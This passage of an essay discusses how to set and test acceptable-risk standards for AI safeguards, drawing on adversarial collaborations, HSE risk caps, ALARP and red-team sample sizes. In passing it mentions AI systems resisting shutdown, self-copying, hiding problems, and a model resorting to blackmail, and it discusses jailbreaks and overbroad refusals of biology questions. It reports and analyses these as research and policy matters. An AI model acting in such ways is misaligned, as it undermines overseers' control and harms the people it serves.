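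Developers should also say whether they would drop an objection if it were met. Suppose a company refuses to publish the level of risk it will accept because attackers might learn from it. A regulator could offer to read the document in confidence. If the company still refuses, attackers were not its only reason. It may have other legitimate reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, but the regulator can't address them until the company discloses them.

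The officials who restricted Fable 5 do better on this test than some of their opponents might expect. They lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report, which suggests that the jailbreak was a real reason for the restrictions, even if suspicion of China was another.

### Whether the rival option faces the same demand

A demand can be sincere and stay the same for years but still be unfair if the person making it applies it only to the option he dislikes. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigour in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He begins with an example from the philosopher John Perry. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the river is always changing. In Perry's example, another Greek claims Heraclitus's ox on the grounds that it has changed since Heraclitus bought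 it and is no longer his. Perry expects that Heraclitus would quickly have found a looser standard for what counts as the same ox.

Alexander objects to applying a strict principle selectively, not to strictness itself. If Heraclitus applied his principle to everyone, nobody could own anything, which would be impractical but even-handed. Applying it only to other people's property would give him an advantage over them.

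A critic makes an isolated demand if he rejects a classifier because nobody can prove that it will hold for a year, then recommends a licensing scheme without asking how long that would hold. So does a company that demands conclusive proof of harm before accepting a regulation but releases its own model after a few weeks of tests. In both cases, the requirement may be reasonable, but it decides the matter only because it is applied to one side.

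Sometimes there is a good reason to ask more of one option. The security leaders who signed the open letter about Fable 5 were in effect accusing the government of an isolated demand, since it had restricted one company's models but not others that could find the same flaws. Officials replied that no other model was as dangerous. That is the right kind of reply, because people can check whether the models differ in that way.

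### Getting people to state their standard

These tests are easier to apply if people write down what would change their minds before they see the evidence, preferably with numbers. Suppose three experts will each spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards. The critic says his confidence will rise from 33% to 60% if all three fail and drop to 5% if any of them succeeds. By Yudkowsky's rule, those figures are consistent only if he thinks there is about a 51% chance that all three will fail. If he has also said he is 90% sure that at least one will succeed, his present confidence should be nearer 10% than 33%. The developer can point this out before testing starts, when there is no result to defend.

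Two people who have done this can compare their answers and look for a crux, a fact that would change both their minds. Suppose the developer says a jailbreak of her model matters little because open-weight models give the same help. She can say whether she would change her mind if novices using a jailbroken copy of her model did far better on a harmless laboratory task than novices using an open-weight model. The critic can say whether he would drop his objection if they did no better. If both say yes, they can stop arguing about filters and run the comparison. If either says no, they have learned that they were arguing about something else.

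In an adversarial collaboration, researchers go further and design a whole study with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. One participant remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

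Most of the scholars found these projects harder than their usual work, but most also thought the results were better, and 27 said they would do it again. These figures are probably too favorable, because the participants were rating their own work and, of the 87 people Isch and colleagues wrote to, nobody who had started a collaboration without finishing it replied.

Their advice would suit a developer and a critic who wanted to test a safeguard together. They recommended choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, finding a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, writing an agreement at the start that is almost like a contract, and publishing a plan of the methods. One scholar said everyone had to agree beforehand on what a good project looked like instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected. One arbiter avoided learning which experimental condition was which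 until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The most thorough attempt to do this for AI risk addressed a much larger question than whether one safeguard works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

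The 11 sceptics included nine "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions, and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant 31.

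The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% before the project to 0.12% after it, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even that small drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

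Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about the next few years doesn't explain much of it either. The Institute asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

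Its illustrations of a useful crux follow Yudkowsky's rule. In one, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 25%. Neither side can expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average, but each can expect the other's to if they disagree about how likely the event is.

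The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not have changed the other group's views. If something similar is true of safeguards, a developer could answer one critic thoroughly and still not satisfy another.

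The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The Institute traced much of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind what humans did to large mammals on most continents.

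This was a small project whose organisers picked participants for their strong disagreement, and most of its questions will not be settled until 2030. It still shows that intelligent people can spend weeks on each other's arguments and hardly change their minds, without anyone cheating or shifting a standard. Disputes about safeguards should be easier to settle, because testers can often get an answer within days.

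### Whether anyone can test the case for catastrophe

Herley's complaint that nothing could prove security advice wrong also comes up in arguments about AI catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's training methods give AI systems preferences that nobody can predict and that will almost certainly conflict with ours, and that an AI with enough power would kill everyone in pursuit of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable" in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

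Barnett and colleagues want predictions about present models that could turn out to be wrong. They don't expect anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues think that anyone could dismiss any behaviour this way. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everybody, which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

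One defence is that the argument is logical, so it does not depend on observations of today's models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until models are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. If those people first asked for a demonstration and now ask for a more natural one, they may have moved their standard, but their objection to the experiment may also be fair. S.K. offers another defence in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply, arguing that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying.

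If S.K. is right, both theories predict that today's models will not try to kill us, so the fact that they haven't tried barely helps us choose between the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely while counting bad behaviour in their favour. Their online appendix lists cases that they say their theory predicts, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If these cases support the theory, their absence would have counted somewhat against it, and the theory should lose a little support if such cases become rarer as models improve.

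Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They count friendly behaviour against the theory, but when models behave badly, they call the behaviour "distinctly human", noting that Hitler was a real person. If kindness and cruelty both count as human, it is unclear what would count as an alien motive. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which the model asked its users to post about on Reddit. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that one odd habit proves little, but they should also say what stronger evidence would look like.

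Part of the dispute is over which argument critics should answer. Another commenter, who finds the general case for catastrophe fairly convincing, thought that Barnett and colleagues should have answered the best version of that case as well as the book's. The commenter argued that an AI would not need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences might be dangerous too. A third replied that alien preferences are central to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that an argument without them is no longer theirs. Both are right, but refuting the book would not refute everyone who worries about AI.

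The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to say where to point a telescope tonight. Likewise, someone whose theory makes catastrophe almost inevitable should be able to predict something distinctive about the years before it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post whose writer takes the danger seriously, agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the theory needs testable predictions about earlier AI systems, and is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

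The objection is much weaker against people who think only that the danger is too likely to ignore. S.K. argues that even a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, and people can doubt that the chance is close to zero without a detailed theory. Confident optimists also need to explain their view. One forum commenter estimated a less than 0.001% chance that a single person or AI will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years, and called the figure a guess.

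The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said they would worry less if testers had still not found self-copying and resistance to shutdown by 2030. A narrower disagreement, between Barnett and colleagues and their opponents, might also be testable. Barnett and colleagues think that developers can keep finding and fixing problems as models gradually become more powerful, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such fixes have to work the first time once an AI is powerful enough to kill us, and S.K. worries that a model could hide its problems in the meantime. Nobody can safely test fixes on an AI that powerful, but researchers can check whether fixes that worked on one model still work on a stronger one. Both sides could say in advance how often they expect those fixes to fail.

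### Questions for critics and defenders

- How confident are you that this safeguard is adequate, and how confident were you before the last answer or test?
- What result would make you more confident, what result would make you less confident, and by how much?
- If somebody settled the point you are making now, what else would you still need?
- Do you ask the same of the option you prefer, and if not, what difference between the two justifies that?
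- How many of the latest serious findings were of a new kind, and who decided what counts as a kind?
- By what date should we expect to see evidence if you are wrong?
- What have you learned since you set your requirement that would justify changing it?

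## How to choose the bar

Anyone who agrees to write down a standard in advance still has to decide how demanding it should be. The forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* supports this step with a comparison to engineering. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, so they can test whether it passes or fails for a particular job. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a language model. Testers can look for known faults, but the post argues that calling a model safe is meaningless if nobody has settled what would make it unsafe.

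Several readers objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not anybody has written a standard for it, and that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe to be near without one. Another reader argued that skilled testers learn something when they try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model and fail. The writer conceded that some things are safe or unsafe without our knowing it, and settled on the narrower claim that people can't call a system safe in a particular way unless they can describe how it could turn out to be unsafe in that way. This seems right. A model may be harmless without any standard, but a company that tells the public it is harmless should be able to describe the result that would prove that claim wrong.

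Safety engineers make similarly limited claims. In a safety case, they use a structured argument, backed by evidence, to argue that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Someone then has to decide what "acceptably" means. Industries have done this by capping the probability of harm, requiring every reasonable precaution, comparing a new system with existing ones, or weighing harm against benefit.

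### A cap on the probability of harm

A cap is the highest acceptable chance of a stated harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI companies handle risk, cites a cap from American aviation. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets this figure, so a manufacturer can't relax it when a launch is near.

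Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also publishes caps. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE write down how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE later noted that this attitude to industrial risk, and especially the word "tolerable", was new. The table gives the main figures from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's guide to how it makes decisions.

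| Kind of risk | Chance per year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's death | 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for most workers |
| Death of a member of the public, from a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit |
| Anybody's death | 1 in 1,000,000 | Below this, broadly acceptable |
| One industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Upper limit |

HSE did not calculate these limits from first principles. The last one comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. After improvements to the plants, government ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE adopted that level as a guide for other major industrial sites. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of disaster. The limits are backstops, and most industries stay well within them. In 1999–2000, for example, about one British construction worker in 21,000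 died at work.

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the risk is imposed on the public. That distinction matters for AI, since the victims of a weapon made with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot.

A cap on each person's risk, however, can hide large differences in how many people could die at once. Suppose one technology gives each of the world's 8 billion people a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody at once. Both put each person's risk exactly at HSE's limit for the public. The first would kill about 800,000 people every year. The second would probably kill nobody for centuries, but it would carry about a 1% chance of human extinction each century.

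This is why HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years kills an average of 0.01 people a year. If a regulator kept that average the same for larger disasters, an event that killed 5 million people would have to be rarer than once in 500 million years. The regulator might well want something stricter, because HSE says society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. HSE has not proposed this calculation for AI, but it gives a sense of what treating a language model like a chemical plant would require.

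### As low as reasonably practicable

A cap gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, even if the reduction would be cheap. British law deals with this through the standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, part of an underground road in a mine collapsed and killed a man named Edwards. The Board argued that shoring up the road would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's short account of the case, *Reasonably Practicable*.

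The law in question came close to setting an absolute bar. As the legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, mine owners had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and were liable unless they proved that this was not reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide how wide that exception was. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out the precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

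ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company takes a precaution if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the company must take the precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between, though it expects companies to accept a larger disproportion between cost and benefit when the risk is larger.

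The classifier example in the first section shows how the calculation would work for AI. The stricter threshold stopped 80 more harmful requests and blocked about 45,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs its user £1 in wasted time, and each harmful request would have led to a £100 fraud, the stricter threshold prevents £8,000 of harm at a cost of £45,000. The cost is more than five times the benefit, so the company could reasonably argue that it is grossly disproportionate. But if one in 10,000 of the harmful requests would have led to a disaster costing £1 billion, the threshold prevents an average of £8 million of harm, and the company should clearly adopt it. The decision depends almost entirely on how often a harmful request would lead to a disaster, which nobody knows.

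ALARP would have helped both the critic and the developer in the nerve-agent conversation. HSE warns its staff against demanding one protective barrier after another, because they can insist on a barrier only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The critic could still have kept naming possible failures, but he would have had to accept that the developer might object to the cost of preventing each one. The developer would have lost some excuses too, because HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a precaution or assume that a practice is good because the whole industry follows it.

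ALARP fits AI safeguards less well in deciding whose costs count. HSE counts the costs to the company that has the duty, but much of a classifier's burden falls on users whose requests it wrongly blocks. Another HSE rule helps with this. If a factory protects its workers by blowing fumes outside, it has to subtract the harm to its neighbours from the benefit. By the same reasoning, if a cybersecurity classifier stops defenders from repairing their software, as Moussouris feared after the dispute over Fable 5, any resulting attacks count against the classifier.

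ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every precaution were ruinously expensive, a company could take none of them and still comply, however dangerous its product was. HSE therefore combines ALARP with the caps. Above the upper limit, it normally forbids the activity whatever the benefits. Between that limit and one in a million, it tolerates a risk that the company has made as low as reasonably practicable. Below one in a million, it usually requires nothing more unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable.

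### No worse than the alternatives

European transport regulators use a principle called "globalement au moins aussi bon" (French for "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones. Anthropic defended Fable 5 similarly, arguing that the reported jailbreak gave people nothing they could not get from other public models.

With this bar, people don't have to estimate how likely a disaster is, only whether the new system makes it more likely, which they can sometimes test. But the answer depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies use several. Some compare a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. A jailbroken model that teaches a novice no more than today's open-weight models adds no risk compared with those models,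 but it can add a great deal compared with the world before they were released.

A baseline that moves with each release is the least safe of these. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, and it gets worse if companies may also lower their safeguards to match a weaker competitor's. A company can avoid this problem by fixing its baseline to a specific date.

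Even with a fixed baseline, the bar should account for how many people a model would help, as well as which capabilities it would add. Suppose a patient novice could assemble a set of instructions from a library in six months, and a jailbroken model gives them to him in a day. He could have learned all of it without the model, but far more people will spend a day on a project than six months.

### Weighing benefit against harm

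In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used historical death statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts. He thought that society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and costs of technology through trial, error and correction. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from activities imposed on them. He also found that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of benefit, which would mean that people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

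*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reanalyzed the same data and did not support these figures. Starr had based the third-power rule partly on miners' wages, which were higher where mining was more dangerous. When Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour, for what miners would earn even if the work were safe, the relationship between wages and risk was roughly linear. For other activities that people chose, the best fit was a power of 1.8, and for activities imposed on them it was about the sixth power, though the latter fit used only three data points. The two lines also crossed, so they could not support a fixed ratio of 1,000. The estimates of benefit were also uncertain. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, and a different but reasonable method gave about $100.

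Starr attached proper warnings to his numbers, as Otway and Cohen acknowledge. The deeper problem is that statistics show which risks people have put up with, often without good information, and people may not have approved of those risks. In 1978 psychologists instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants mostly thought that current risks were too high, and the risks they saw had little to do with the benefits they saw. But they said more risk would be acceptable for activities they considered more beneficial. Their judgments also depended on other features of a risk, which helps explain why nuclear power can feel more dangerous than cars, even though cars kill far more people.

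The views of a small group of civic-minded Americans in the 1970s can't set a bar for AI. Still, if people think many existing risks are too high, a company that shows its model is no worse than those risks has not shown that the public accepts the model. Direct weighing can also be unfair, since the people who benefit from a model are often not the people it endangers. And HSE points out that under a pure comparison of costs and benefits, a large enough benefit could justify any risk.

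### The case for an absolute bar

Starr's process of trial, error and correction depends on people surviving the errors. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines change their practices. Nobody can do this after human extinction, and a society might not manage it after an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of the population. For harms like these, it makes no sense to set a bar that relies on learning from failures. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood".

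An attacker may also need to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt to get a complete weapon design has a one in a million chance of getting past a company's safeguards. If people make a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. To keep the total chance to 1%, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to about one in 100 million. A failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter may therefore be far too high for this purpose. But an attacker who gets the design still has to build the weapon, and a company that monitors its traffic may stop an attacker long before the millionth attempt.

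The possibility that a risk estimate is wrong can raise the overall risk. Suppose a careful analysis puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. If the developer improved the safeguards enough to cut the analysis's estimate tenfold, the overall chance would still be about 10 in a million. Having outsiders check the analysis would do more good.

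These are good arguments for a very demanding bar, but none of them makes zero risk attainable. HSE tells its staff that nobody can eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it. A usable version of the bar would forbid the activity until its developer shows, with plenty of room for error, that the chance of catastrophe is below some tiny figure. The main difference between this near-absolute bar and an ordinary cap is that not knowing the risk becomes a reason to wait, whereas people applying an ordinary cap may let the activity go ahead on a best guess.

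Even some of the people most worried about AI do not ask for perfect or provable safety. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that could complete one decisive engineering task with a "less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people". He accepts those odds because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everybody. His bar is therefore "no worse than the alternatives", and people who do not share his view of the alternative have no reason to accept his figure.

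### Whether imperfect safeguards make the final failure worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, challenges every practical bar. It compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she does. If the comparison is a good one, safeguards that pass a test may do more harm than safeguards that fail it, because developers will trust them with more powerful systems. The argument depends on the assumptions that failure is inevitable, that damage grows with power, and that safeguards lead to more powerful systems.

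Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance of a catastrophic failure stays at 1% a year, it adds up to about 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if safety work cuts the yearly chance by a tenth each year, the total can never exceed 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this. They may be right, but that is a forecast about research that people can check as the years pass, and we can choose a bar without accepting it first.

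The damage from an AI failure probably grows with the AI's power, up to a point. Once a failing AI could kill everybody, delaying the failure can't make it worse, and the delay gives people more years to live and more time to find a solution. So the argument that delay makes failure worse is most convincing for systems that are dangerous but not yet able to kill everybody.

People can do more about the link between safeguards and power than about any other assumption. A classifier raises the stakes only if the company would otherwise have withheld the model. A regulator can weaken the link by applying the bar to the model and its safeguards together. If the rule requires only that expert testers need 200 hours to get past the safeguards, a company can meet it with a far more dangerous model, and the expected harm rises. If the rule instead caps the total expected harm, the company has to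 strengthen its safeguards before it can release the more dangerous model.

Anyone who still accepts all the assumptions should want the climber to come down. If every available safeguard makes the eventual disaster worse, then nobody should build such systems, which is a case for an absolute bar on building them.

### What AI companies measure instead

Aviation and nuclear regulators state their bars in terms of harm, while AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might require stronger protection once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on who wants to cause harm, what other tools they have and how well the safeguards hold. Without those facts, it is hard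 to tell whether a safeguard is too weak or stronger than it needs to be.

When a model crosses a threshold, some companies' frameworks call for stopping a release or halting development, while others require stricter safeguards at each higher threshold. Few frameworks explain how to combine separate risks into a judgment about the whole model.

Capability thresholds have an advantage: testers can measure a model's capabilities in a few weeks, while nobody can directly measure the chance that it will contribute to an attack. A company could keep this advantage by working backwards from the level of harm it will accept. Suppose it thinks that 100 people a year seriously try to make a certain weapon, that a tenth of them would turn to its model, and that unrestricted help would raise each one's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add an average of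 0.1 attacks a year. If the company will accept adding no more than one attack in 1,000 years, its safeguards may fail against only one in 100 of the people who turn to its model.

The company now has a bar for its safeguards, and outsiders can see where it came from. They can dispute the 100 people or the one percentage point without arguing about safety in general. They can also work out that the bar would tighten to one in 500 if a new model raised the chance of success by five points.

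The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial solution. Companies that sign it define their acceptable levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code's required safety margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after testing, tests missing some of its capabilities, and people getting round its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must either add protection and assess the model again, or hold it back or recall it.

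The code requires a company to set a bar and to explain any decision that a model has met it. Unlike the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft, the code does not set a maximum probability of harm, so two companies could sign it, choose very different bars and both comply. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies' frameworks often leave out the safety margin.

### The difficulty of estimating rare harms

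HSE can say that gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s because the accidents were counted. Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, or of an AI system escaping its makers' control, in this way. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in N years of operation, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance is below about 3 in N. To show from the record alone that a chemical plant meets the limit of one large accident in 5,000 years, its owners would need about 15,000 years of operation without one. They could pool the records of many similar plants, but this is harder for AI companies because they replace their models every few months, and each new model can do things that the last one couldn't.

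Besides checking the record, engineers in older industries trace the combinations of faults that could cause a disaster and multiply the probabilities of the faults in each combination. Feakins and colleagues stress that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because they did not crash in tests. Multiplying works well when parts fail independently at known rates. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in 100 and their failures are unrelated, one attack in a million gets through all three. But attackers look for methods that defeat several safeguards at once. If an attack that beats the first safeguard has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, one in 400 gets through.

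Estimates based on guesses can also vary enormously. In the weapon example, if each of the three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the acceptable failure rate could be anywhere from about one person in 2,700 to about one in four. Those extremes are less likely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, a company that published "one in 100" without the range would give a false impression of precision.

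Companies can ask experts for their estimates, but experts disagree too. Under a 1% cap on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, development could continue based on the typical sceptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, but would have to stop based on the typical concerned participant's. So besides choosing a cap, someone has to decide whose estimate counts and what to do when honest estimates fall on both sides of it.

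### Matching the bar to the harm

For harms that are common and mostly reversible, such as spam, petty fraud and abusive messages, it makes sense to weigh a safeguard's benefits against its drawbacks and lean towards safety, as ALARP does. These harms happen often enough for a company to measure whether a stricter filter helps, and it can soon change the filter if it chose badly. An absolute bar would block a great many harmless requests to prevent harm that people can largely put right.

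When a model's main danger is that it makes existing knowledge easier to use, comparing it with the alternatives is more informative than applying an absolute standard. If a jailbroken model finds the same software flaws as free tools attackers already have, blocking it protects hardly anybody and hinders the people who repair software. The company should compare the model with the alternatives available on a fixed date and consider how many more people could now use the knowledge. The comparison is a poor guide when the alternatives are intolerable. If an open-weight model already gives dangerous help with a pandemic weapon, a second model that gives the same help may still reach people who would not have found the first.

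Serious harms with a natural limit, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, call for a cap on risk, with ALARP applied below it. Patients have not chosen the risk, so the cap should be stricter than one for harms that users bring on themselves. Companies and governments have some records of such attacks, and insurers and security firms have experience of their cost, so estimates of the risk will be rough but informed. ALARP's requirement to take every reasonable precaution matters here because it applies even if the cap is somewhat wrong.

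A near-absolute bar suits mass death and other irreversible harms, because estimates are least reliable for these and society can't learn from a mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which is roughly what such a bar requires while a company's classifiers can't reliably tell dangerous questions from ordinary ones. The delays and refusals did nontrivial harm to biologists' work, some of which might have saved lives. But the block, unlike a pandemic, could be reversed once the company had a better classifier.

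The same model can pose all of these dangers, so a company needs several bars. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some industries let a company offset a new risk with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, which is reasonable for risks of a similar kind. A company whose model slightly increases petty fraud can fairly point to the fraud that the model helps banks catch. It should not be able to offset a chance of mass death in the same way, because the people who would die have not agreed to the exchange and a reduction in some lesser harm would not help them.

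## How to test a safeguard against the bar

Suppose a company sells a model that could help people break into computer systems, and the harm it fears most is an attack that shuts down a hospital. Following the last section's suggestion for serious harms with a natural limit, the company has set a cap of 0.05 additional shutdowns a year, or one every 20 years. Nobody can observe this rate directly before a release, so the company has to work out what test result would show that it has met the cap.

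### From the cap to a number of attempts

Let N be the number of people who seriously try to use the model for such an attack in a year, and p the share of them who get past the safeguards. Let q be the chance that someone who gets past them causes a shutdown that would not otherwise have happened. The expected number of additional shutdowns a year is N × p × q. The company's experts estimate that N is 500 and q is 0.002. Since 500 × 0.002 = 1, the expected number of additional shutdowns a year equals p, and the company meets its cap if at most 5% of these people get through.

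The chance q is small because most people would fail even with the model's help, and some who succeed could have done so with other tools. If q were 0.0001, the company would need no safeguards, since the model would add only 0.05 shutdowns a year even if all 500 people got through. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an argument based on what a model cannot do an "inability safety case". Once a model has dangerous abilities, as the company's does in this example, its developer needs a "control safety case", which rests on measures that prevent misuse.

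To measure p, the company hires people to attack the safeguards, each working alone, and counts how many get through. If p were 5%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.95, and n independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 attempts and 4.8% for 59. So if 59 attempts all fail, the company can say with 95% confidence that p is below 5%, because safeguards with p at or above the 5% cap would stop all 59 less than one time in 20. The probability that the safeguards meet the cap isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good they were likely to be before the test.

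A company needs 93 attempts to be able to pass despite one successful attempt, and 181 to be able to pass despite four. All three tests are equally strict with safeguards that only just miss the cap, but good safeguards are much more likely to pass the larger ones, as the table shows.

| True share who get through | Chance of passing: 59 attempts, no success | Chance of passing: 93 attempts, at most one success | Chance of passing: 181 attempts, at most four successes |
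|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |

A safeguard that lets through only 1% of attackers, a fifth of what the cap allows, would still fail the smallest test almost half the time. A developer who chooses that test to save money may delay a good product.

The estimate of q affects the size of the test even more. If q is 0.02 instead of 0.002, each success is ten times as dangerous, so p has to be below 0.5% and the company needs 598 attempts without a success. Someone who distrusts the company's estimate of q should dispute it before disputing the choice of testers.

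By the same arithmetic, tests can't establish that a safeguard meets a near-absolute bar. If the harm were a pandemic and the company accepted one additional pandemic in a million years, p would have to be below one in a million, and showing that would take about three million clean attempts. For harms like that, red-teaming can reveal that a safeguard is inadequate, but it can supply only a small part of the case that it is adequate.

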